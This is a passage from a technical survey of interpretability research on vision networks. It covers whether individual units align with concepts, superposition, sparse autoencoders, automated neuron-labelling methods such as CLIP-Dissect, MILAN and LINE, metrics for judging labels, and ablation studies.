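$$g'(r) = g(Q^{T} r)$$

gives the same answer for every image, because $Q^T$ undoes the rotation. Where the next layer simply multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, it can absorb the correction by using $WQ^T$ instead.

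This proves that suitable later layers exist, but training might not find them. To test this, Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy on 365 kinds of scene, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the later layers from new random weights. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original representation and to 51.7% with a rotated one. Axis alignment evidently makes little difference to how well the later layers perform, and two networks can be about equally accurate even if one has far fewer labelled units. This doesn't explain why training the whole network produces aligned units at all.

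### Why the unit axes might be special

The likeliest reason is the non-linear function that follows the weights. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, studied which changes of axes such a function permits. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces each negative value with zero and acts on every unit separately. Godfrey and colleagues looked for invertible matrices $A$ that can be applied before the ReLU and matched by another invertible matrix $B$ after it:

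$$\text{ReLU}(Ax) = B\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

They proved that the only operations that qualify are reordering the units, multiplying each by a positive number, or doing both. A rotation generally does not qualify. For example, ReLU turns the point $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. The 45-degree rotation above moves the same point to $(0, -1.41)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$. No invertible matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 0)$, so the later layers cannot undo the rotation's effect.

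Godfrey and colleagues took a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes, transformed its representation just before a ReLU, and retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling did. This is consistent with the retraining result of Zhou and colleagues, who rotated the representation after the ReLU.

Godfrey and colleagues then repeated the rotation test on three networks trained on ImageNet. In an ordinary ResNet-50, whose blocks each end with a ReLU, the share of units with a label fell as the rotation grew. In a version without that final ReLU, the share stayed level. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at that point, it rose. The two networks without the function had far fewer labelled units before rotation, which might explain why the share didn't fall but not why it rose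 in ConvNeXt. Axis alignment therefore seems to depend on where in a network one looks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses the term "privileged basis" for axes that a network's design singles out in this way.

Even where the axes are privileged, separately trained networks use them somewhat differently. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small network to the late layers of another trained from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points at all but one of the points where they joined the networks. When it could also mix units, accuracy hardly fell. Many units therefore have a rough counterpart in the other network, but some of what the layers represent carries over only through mixtures of units.

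### Batch normalisation

The drop in detectors that Zhou and colleagues observed under batch normalisation may have a related cause. They suggest that batch normalisation "whitens" the activations, or evens out their scales, which lets the network rotate its axes easily during training. The effect would then resemble that of a random rotation. Lower accuracy does not explain the drop, since their AlexNet was slightly more accurate with batch normalisation (50.5%) than without it (50.0%).

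They offer this as an intuition, but it is incomplete. Standard batch normalisation rescales each unit separately without mixing units, and ReLU permits positive rescaling. The procedure therefore cannot rotate anything by itself, although it might make it easier for training to do so. ResNet and DenseNet, the two networks with the most unique detectors in the earlier comparison, both use batch normalisation, so the result from one modified AlexNet may not hold for other designs.

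### What the test leaves open

The rotation test shows that units match concepts better than random directions do, but not that they match better than every other direction. Random directions are a weak baseline because, in 256 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 86 degrees from any given direction. If "lamp" had its own direction between several axes, random draws would almost never come near it.

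*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a tiny network with two inputs in which neither hidden unit corresponds to either input. After a change of axes, each hidden dimension equals the corresponding input. Someone who examined only the units would wrongly conclude that the network does not represent its inputs separately.

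The test also does not show that each unit has only one meaning. A unit can pass the IoU cut-off even when much of its active area covers other things. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) addresses a separate question, whether the network needs its labelled units, by removing them.

### Concepts spread over several units

To compare units with directions chosen for the purpose, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a separate mixture for each concept in Broden. Their main subject was an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Each unit first produces a mask of the places where it exceeds its usual threshold $T_k$. The masks then vote on every pixel, which counts as part of the concept if

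$$\sum_k w_k \,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k] > 0$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ at that place, and the bracketed term is one if the activation exceeds the threshold and zero otherwise. A unit above its threshold counts toward the concept if its weight $w_k$ is positive and against it if the weight is negative. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one set of images and measured IoU on another. A single unit is the special case where one weight is one and the rest are zero.

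In the last convolutional layer, the mixture did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of the 682 concepts that have outlines, compared with 91.6% in the first layer. On the easier task of deciding whether an image contains the concept, mixtures matched or beat the best unit for 88.1% of concepts in the last layer. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training images, where the mixture overfitted, or very small objects.

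The number of units needed depended on the concept and the task. For outlining a concept in an image, performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For recognising whether an image contains a concept, performance stopped improving by about 50 units in most categories. Combining units raised scores five- to sixfold in networks trained by self-supervision, compared with two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels, so self-supervised networks may spread each concept across more units.

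Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often one unit was the best for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of units were the best unit for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing was inevitable there, since the layer has so few units that each would serve 10.7 concepts on average. Sharing in the later layers is more informative. Unit 66 of the last convolutional layer outlined sheep, horses and cows. It seems to respond to the torsos of farm animals, so it might encode a single concept that Broden has no label for.

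The better scores do not prove that the network itself combines these units to represent the concept, because a mixture fitted to "horse" can use any unit that helps locate horses, including units for grass. In the last convolutional layer, a unit's own IoU for a concept was significantly correlated with its weight in the mixture for 82% of concepts, so labels for single units are a partial but useful guide to the mixtures.

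### Describing a unit by a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labeled single units, but with longer formulas that join Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many possible formulas to test them all, so the search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each by one more concept, and repeats.

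"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes with logical formulas of up to ten concepts. The mean IoU was 0.099, compared with 0.059 when each unit was given a single concept, as in Network Dissection. Unit 106, for example, responds to sports grounds in general, which a single label can miss. Its best one-word label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but a ten-concept formula that included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields reached 0.17.

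A longer formula usually fits a unit better even if its concepts are unrelated, so Mu and Andreas read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units. They judged that 88 units (69%) combined concepts in a meaningful way and that 40 (31%) were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. Fifty of the 88 had formulas whose words were plainly related, such as several kinds of tower. Another 28 had a visual theme that was not obvious from the words. For example, the unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails. The remaining 10 detected a narrower version of a Broden concept.

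The 31% describes only the top 0.5% of each unit's activation values. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) looked for a formula to describe each unit in several activation ranges, from weak to strong. About 85% of the 128 units inspected were polysemantic, and only about 15% responded to related concepts across all ranges. Many formulas, such as "black OR blue OR grey", recur across units and probably indicate that a unit has no specific meaning in that range. The 85% may therefore overstate how many units have several distinct meanings, but a label for strong activations still seldom describes the weaker ones.

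La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removed the need for hand-drawn outlines by using a segmentation model that accepts free text to outline any concepts a user lists. For 512 units of a scene-trained ResNet-18, they divided each unit's activations into five ranges and allowed three concepts per formula. In the strongest range, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. With either kind of outline, only about a fifth of the area where a unit was most active lay on the concepts in its formula. The two kinds of outline led to the same label in only 56% of cases in the strongest range, partly because similar things had different names, such as "CD player" and "video player".

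Their second test used a ResNet-50 that classifies bird species. When they dissected it with photographs of everyday scenes, some units matched "pool table" with an IoU of up to 0.328 and "car" with up to 0.22, although the bird photographs used to train the network contained neither. These scores are several times the usual cut-off. A high IoU can reflect the choice of test images more than anything the network learned to recognise.

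### How selective the best units are

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) asked how well a unit separates one class of object from all others. They recorded the activations of 5,210 AlexNet units on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly, then compared several existing measures of selectivity for each unit.

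Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer illustrates the disagreement. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 (98%) showed monarch butterflies. The 2014 study required 75%, so by its standard the unit is a butterfly detector. But the collection contains 1,241 images of monarchs. Of the remaining monarch images, 72 did not activate the unit at all, and the others were spread across its whole range of activation.

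A lower threshold includes more monarch butterflies but also more images of other things. Gale and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises informedness, which is the share of monarch images above the threshold minus the share of other images above it. The unit scored 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Yet by their count, more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not monarchs.

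Monarchs make up only about one in 580 of the images, and this rarity explains much of that last figure, as it would for the airplane unit that Bau and colleagues described in 2020. An informedness of 0.82 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 91%, which is better than the airplane unit's 85.6%. The two groups therefore found units of similar quality but disagreed about what to call them. Gale and colleagues accept that the use of "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, but consider the word misleading for units like these. Their stronger evidence is that the unit responds strongly to only 5% of monarchs, so it cannot be the network's only means of recognising them.

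They also examined the three units with the highest IoU for "bus" in two GoogLeNets and a VGG-16. On average, buses activated these units more than other objects did, but none of the units met the 75% standard. This comparison is somewhat harsh, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a unit's response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as an error.

### Superposition

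Researchers had noticed units with mixed responses before these measurements. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) used optimisation to generate images that strongly activate a unit. For one unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet, the result was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

Such units could arise in two ways. A layer might have one direction per concept, with all the directions at right angles to each other but not aligned with the axes. A rotation would then give each concept its own unit. Or the layer might represent more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so no rotation can give each concept its own axis.

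Three concepts can share two units if their directions point 120 degrees apart:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The two units' values together identify a single concept, though one value alone does not always do so. To read off a concept, a later layer can multiply the two values by the concept's coordinates and add the results. This gives 1 for the concept that is present and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. If A and B appear together, the reading for each drops to 0.5, so this arrangement works best when concepts rarely occur together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) likewise describes non-linear functions as the way networks keep overlapping directions from interfering.

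Superposition fits Fong and Vedaldi's argument that a layer usually has far fewer units than there are things worth recognising in a photograph. It would also explain why mixtures of units outperform single units and why many units respond to unrelated things. But none of the measurements above rules out the simpler possibility of rotated axes, and both may occur in the same layer.

### Whether larger networks have clearer units

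If a shortage of units causes the mixing, larger networks might mix concepts less. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using human participants instead of labelled outlines. They compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

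For each unit, participants saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and about 30 people judged each unit.

Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old. Real photographs helped participants more than artificial images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, in every network where the researchers tried both.

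The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least among those available. For two ResNet-50s, the researchers also drew the images from less extreme points in the unit's range, beginning with the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply even at that first step, and with artificial examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activated a unit most strongly, but had learned little about how it usually responds. The activation values tapered off smoothly with no separate peak at the top, so Zimmermann and colleagues see no sign that the strongest images reflect a distinct kind of response.

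The study does not measure superposition directly. People could score well on a unit with two meanings if the nine examples showed both, and badly on a unit with one hard-to-see meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues state that their method assumes concepts correspond to units, and that scores above chance do not rule out other arrangements. Still, a tenfold increase in size did not visibly make single units more predictable.

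### Sparse autoencoders as a replacement for units

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions by turning a layer's activation vector $h$, with $n$ entries, into a longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries, and then reconstructing $h$ from $z$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_1)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_2$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the new directions, and researchers usually call the entries of $z$ features. A typical training loss, as in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), has two parts:

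$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first part penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of all the features, which favours solutions that describe each activation vector with only a few of them. Because $m$ is much larger than $n$, there can be more features than units, as superposition requires.

The second part also makes the new axes special. The vector $(1, 0)$ has a total size of 1, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes $(0.71, -0.71)$, with a total of 1.41. Rotating a sparse description generally increases this total, and therefore the penalty, so training settles on particular directions. A ReLU privileges the unit axes as a side effect of the network's design, whereas this penalty is there to find directions with sparse activity. But a direction with sparse activity does not necessarily have one meaning,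 and researchers choose $m$ themselves, so they cannot use the method to determine how many concepts a layer represents.

In the vision transformer study described earlier, people rated such features higher than units. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) also reports interpretable features in several kinds of model, including DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels.

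Some models have clearer features than others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) used three human measures to compare features across six large vision models. Models whose features had more compact activity maps tended to score better on all three, but the relation was statistically significant only for agreement between people ($\rho = -0.88$, $p = 0.021$). This is weak evidence about what makes features clear, because the study tested three measures on only six models.

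Much of the evidence for sparse autoencoders still consists of the images that activate a feature most, and the same kind of evidence misled researchers about units. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* warns that such images can fail to explain features whose activity is not confined to one part of the picture. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a coherent set of top images does not show that a feature affects the model's output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by changing it and observing the result. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this by switching on one feature inside the image encoder and having a language model describe what appears to be in the image, which is blank white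 so that the description has to come from the feature.

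## Labels in free text and tests of whether a label is right

Network Dissection can assign a concept only if somebody has outlined examples of it in images or trained a segmentation model to do so. Later methods use models trained on images paired with text, so a label can be almost any word or phrase. This makes it harder to tell which label is right. A unit that responds to dogs and cats might get the label "dog", "pet" or "animal", and some popular checks give two of these labels the same score.

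### CLIP-Dissect: matching activations with words

CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into vectors. CLIP's training brings the vector of an image close to the vector of its caption, so the inner product of an image vector and a text vector indicates how well the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect takes a network, a collection of unlabelled images and a list of words, and outputs one word for each unit:

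1. CLIP scores every word $t_j$ against every image $x_i$, which gives a table of values $P_{ij} = I_i \cdot T_j$.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the program averages each unit's feature map into one number per image.
3. The program compares these numbers with each word's column in the table and picks the word that matches best.

The choice of similarity measure in the third step matters a great deal. *CLIP-Dissect* compares several on the final layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and so has a known right answer. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers, gave the right class for 16% of units. The best measure gave it for 95%:

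$$\text{score}(t,k) = \sum_i \log\big(1 + p_i\,(p(t \mid x_i) - 1)\big) - \log p(t)$$

Here $p(t \mid x_i)$ is the probability that CLIP assigns to word $t$ for image $x_i$. The weight $p_i$ falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the unit most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all the others. The last term lowers the score of words that fit the top images of many units in the layer.

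The label therefore depends on only 100 images and describes the top of the unit's activation range, much as in Network Dissection. Even for the most interpretable units, labels that fit the top 0.1% of images were only loosely related to many images in the top 1%.

The method took less than four minutes to label five layers of a ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It was also more accurate on the final layer of a scene classifier, where 58% of its labels were right, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, even though Network Dissection had the advantage of Broden's human labels. But final-layer units are an easy case, because training forces each of them to match a class name. For hidden units, raters compared the labels with each unit's ten most activating images and gave them an average of 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for randomly chosen words.

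Averaging the feature map discards where in the image the unit was active. This probably explains some of the errors in early layers, where CLIP-Dissect gave the label "zebra" to a unit that probably detects stripes and missed that another unit responded to white backgrounds.

### MILAN: describing the active regions

CLIP-Dissect still chooses labels from a list, although the list is easy to extend. MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), instead generates a phrase, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Its input is the 15 images that activate a unit most, with a mask marking the active region in each.

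To train it, the researchers collected such image sets for about 20,000 units in seven networks, including two image generators. Three people described what each set had in common, which produced 60,000 descriptions. From these, one model learned to estimate $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to the set of regions $E$. A second model learned $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidates and chooses the one with the highest value of

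$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

If two phrases fit the regions equally well, the second term favours the rarer one, which is usually more specific.

The researchers compared the output with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four classifiers held out from training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. MILAN also worked on generators, scoring about 0.5 when trained on other units of the same generator and 0.34 when trained only on classifiers. Its mistakes included labelling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and a unit for crowds "athletes", apparently because it described the surroundings of the marked regions. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for free-text labels, identifies the need for human descriptions as MILAN's main limit on tasks beyond its training collection.

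The researchers used MILAN's descriptions to audit classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces. They searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and found 142 units that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the original photographs.

### LINE: proposing a label and testing it

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single description with repeated guesses and tests. It needs a unit's activations but not the network's weights. It first measures the unit's response to photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet classes and starts a scoreboard with the five highest-scoring class names and five random ones. A language model then uses the scoreboard to generate a new concept, for example "red fruit" after "strawberry" and "cherry". A text-to-image model makes five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation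 on them becomes the concept's score.

After ten rounds, the language model proposes one broader concept that summarises the top three. The output is the highest-scoring label, the full list of scores and the pictures. For one unit, the search moved from "pool table" to "weightlifting". The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower, so it did not replace "weightlifting".

On the CoSy benchmark, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95 across six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect. AUC is the probability that the unit responds more strongly to a picture generated from its label than to an unrelated image, so chance is 0.5. LINE selects labels by their effect on generated pictures, and some of its lead comes from the benchmark using the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its score fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

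The language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units on average, so most units kept an ImageNet class name. The loop can fail when the starting names are far from the right concept, as happened with a unit for graduation clothes. If a unit has several meanings, the search may cover only one of them. LINE cannot confirm a concept that the image generator cannot draw, which limits its use on medical or satellite images.

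### Contrasting examples

A label based only on activating images may name something that merely tends to appear alongside the unit's real concept. Spider webs often come with spiders, for instance. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, address this by pairing each of a unit's 30 most activating images with the most similar image that activates the unit less than average. Similarity here means closeness of CLIP vectors. If $\phi^+$ is the vector of an activating image and $\phi^-$ that of its partner, both of length one, the method computes

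$$v = \phi^+ - \gamma\,\langle \phi^+, \phi^- \rangle\,\phi^-$$

$\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the shared content to remove. Suppose the first coordinate stands for "web" and the second for "spider". An activating image at (0.6, 0.8) is closer to "spider" than to "web". If its partner shows a spider without a web, at (0, 1), the inner product is 0.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the result is (0.6, 0), which matches "web". The method adds these vectors for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to images with higher activation, and outputs the candidate label whose text vector fits the sum best. In a similar real case, it labelled a sparse autoencoder feature "spider web" where other methods gave "spider" or "garden spider".

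Candidate labels can come from a fixed list or from a vision-language model that is given the activating images and a comparison set and describes what appears only in the activating ones. Of the 600 labels the model produced this way, 529 were distinct, compared with 390 when it was given only the activating images.

Bouanani and colleagues generated pictures of each label and measured the unit's average activation on them as a percentage of its maximum on real photographs. Across two convolutional networks and two sparse autoencoders, this averaged about 45% for their method and 43% for CLIP-Dissect when both could use the extra candidate labels, and 41% and 38% when neither could. The extra candidates therefore helped more than the subtraction, and most of their benefit remained when the vision-language model received only images that activated the unit.

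Subtraction can also remove too much. The contrasting images for an elephant feature showed other animals in the same habitat, and full subtraction changed its label to "elephant tree", which is a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 restored an elephant label. Full subtraction also did poorly in a network for diagnosing skin lesions, where CLIP saw the paired images as almost identical (an average similarity of 0.96), and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 again worked better.

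### What a score has to distinguish

Researchers reported the results of these four methods in four different ways, which makes the numbers hard to compare. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) brought 19 evaluation methods into one framework. Each method compares a list of the unit's activations on a set of images with a list of numbers indicating whether the label applies to each image. The methods differ in the source of the second list, the images, and the metric used to compare the lists.

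Their example is a unit that responds only to pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the first three activate the unit. Let $A$ be the number of images that activate the unit, $C$ the number that fit the label and $B$ the number that do both. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B}{A}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{B}{C}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{B}{A + C - B}$$

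| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", since all three activating images show animals. Precision is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", since every dog and every cat activates the unit. Only IoU is highest for "pet" alone. (Some researchers treat the unit as a detector of the concept instead of treating the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, and this swaps the names of recall and precision.)

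Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests that any metric should pass. The missing-labels test starts with a good label and unmarks a random half of the images that fit it, which imitates a label that is too specific. The extra-labels test marks random additional images until twice as many are marked, which imitates a label that is too general. The score should fall in both tests, and a metric passes if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The metric must meet this threshold both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

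Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, IoU and F1. The table gives their results for real units, along with four metrics that failed, for comparison.

| Metric | Units whose score fell with missing labels | Units whose score fell with extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
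| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| AUC, as used for LINE | 52.8% | 100% | no |

Correlation measures whether images that fit the label tend to have higher activations than the rest:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, $c_i$ indicates whether the label applies, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each list. Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, combines precision and recall over all cut-offs for deciding that a label applies. F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, so it ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

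Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 100,000 images and its label fits exactly those ten. If the label is changed to fit ten other images as well, the ten errors lower accuracy from 1 to 0.9999 but halve IoU. Accuracy barely changes because nearly all the images neither activate the unit nor fit the label.

Oikarinen and colleagues also checked how reliably each metric scored right labels above wrong ones, mostly for final-layer units. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Metrics that need a cut-off for counting a unit as active probably lose information about how strongly it responds. Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement for a metric and is little evidence that any particular label is right.

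### Why ratings of top images measure only recall

In the usual human study, raters see a unit's most activating images and say whether the label fits them. This measures recall, the share of activating images that fit the label ($B/A$). For the pets unit, raters would see two dogs and a cat and would accept "animal" as readily as "pet", because they would never see the bear, the monkey or the flamingo, which count against "animal".

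This affects the 75% standard of the 2014 study, the 2017 ratings of Network Dissection's labels and the ratings of CLIP-Dissect. Raters' approval is still evidence that a label is not wrong or too narrow, because recall falls in both cases. It does not show that other images fitting the label activate the unit. For example, most monarchs did not strongly activate the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues examined. MILAN's evaluation has a similar limitation, because the human descriptions that MILAN is meant to match are also based on top images.

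Tests on generated pictures err in the opposite direction, because they can miss that a label is too narrow. A picture made from the label "dog" would activate the pets unit as much as one made from "pet", so the average activation would not expose the error. AUC has the further problem that the supposedly unrelated images may also contain the concept. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC fails the sanity tests, so they also computed correlations on real images. LINE still came first overall, at 0.047 against 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect, although another method beat it on both networks trained on scenes. These correlations are very weak, so even an AUC of 0.95 evidently does not guarantee a strong correlation.

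### Rating labels on all images

Computing a correlation from human judgements would require raters to check every image for every label, although most images would not contain the concept. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 in two ways. They chose the images likely to affect the result most and corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling. They also combined the raters' answers with a model's prediction, allowing for a measured error rate of 13% per answer.

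The study compared five methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. Linear Explanations averaged a correlation of 0.19, CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and the other three averaged about 0.12. Two of those three use language models to write descriptions, and the third chooses among class labels. Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", but here it had to use a single concept. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did best because it is the only one of the five that fits a unit's whole range of activation.

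At a correlation of 0.19, a label accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activation. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a yes-or-no label cannot predict how strongly a unit responds to different images of the same concept. Rater errors lower the correlation further. The correlation also depends heavily on the setup. For CLIP-Dissect on the last block of an ImageNet ResNet-50, this study's automated check gave 0.19, while a similar check by Zaigrajew and colleagues gave 0.033. The ranking of methods within one study is therefore more informative than the values. Even so, none of these figures is evidence that one short label describes most of what a typical unit does.

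A label may also change with the choice of test images. With a list of $|C|$ concepts and a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that it holds for all of them, the bound that Yan and colleagues proved on the error of a measured IoU is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $n$ counts only the images that activate the unit or contain the concept. With 1,000 concepts, 95% confidence and 1,000 such images, the bound is about 0.07, and with 10,000 images it is about 0.02. This is a worst case and treats each image as one independent example, so it does not carry over directly to Network Dissection's pixel counts. It does show why a large collection can still be too small for a rare concept. Yan and colleagues also propose labelling a unit repeatedly on resampled versions of the image collection, and reporting a set of candidate labels that contains the true concept with a chosen probability.

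### What a unit responds to and what it does

All these scores concern input-based explanations, which describe the images that activate a unit. An output-based explanation describes what changes in the network's output when the unit's activation changes. If $f_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $x$, $f_{\neg k}(x)$ the activations of the other units in its layer and $g$ the rest of the network, the two kinds of explanation approximate different functions:

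$$\text{input-based: } x \rightarrow f_k(x), \qquad \text{output-based: } z \rightarrow g\big(z, f_{\neg k}(x)\big)$$

In the second function, $z$ is a value that the researcher sets. A label could predict a unit's activation perfectly even if later layers ignored the unit. Oikarinen and colleagues regard both functions as equally important and note that the same unit may need a different explanation for each. When Zaigrajew and colleagues removed a volcano from a photograph, the activation of a unit labelled "volcano" fell almost to zero. This result supports the label, but editing the image does not show whether the network uses the unit to recognise volcanoes.

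An experiment with MILAN combined the two kinds of evidence. The researchers trained a classifier on ten kinds of object, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the images. Its accuracy was 69.9% on test images without misleading text, but 58.8% on images with random class names, most of them wrong. MILAN's descriptions identified 300 of 1,024 units as responding to text, but did not show which ones caused the errors. The researchers therefore removed each text unit in turn to measure its effect on ordinary validation images, then deleted units cumulatively, starting with the least useful. Deleting 13 units raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. Applying the same procedure to all units, without using the labels, raised it by less than one point.

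## What happens when labelled units are removed from a classifier

A classifier may not use a unit labelled "snow" to recognise ski resorts, even if the label is correct, because later layers may not use the unit's output or may get the same information from other units. Researchers usually test this by ablation, in which they set the unit's whole feature map to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much accuracy falls on images that the network did not train on.

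The choice of zero affects the result. A unit that ends in a ReLU outputs zero wherever it detects nothing, so zeroing it simulates the absence of its concept. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) also tried fixing units at their average values, which damaged performance significantly more than zeroing them. They used zero for their main experiments, and most later studies of classifiers did the same.

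### Class selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know why some networks generalise to new images better than others. They trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, then removed more and more feature maps from each. The five networks that generalised best kept more of their accuracy than the five that generalised worst. If networks that generalise well depend less on any single unit, the units that respond mainly to one class might not be important.

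To test this, they gave each unit a selectivity index:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to only a single class. The researchers then removed units one at a time and recorded the effect on the network's test loss, a measure of its error over all classes.

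In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Removing highly selective units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods that explain networks through their most selective units may be misleading.

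They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as textures or objects. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a unit is equally active on every scene with trees, and half of all scene classes contain trees. Its class selectivity index is about (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.33, although it detects trees perfectly. A unit with a mean activation of 1 on one class and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.82, even if no one can name what it responds to.

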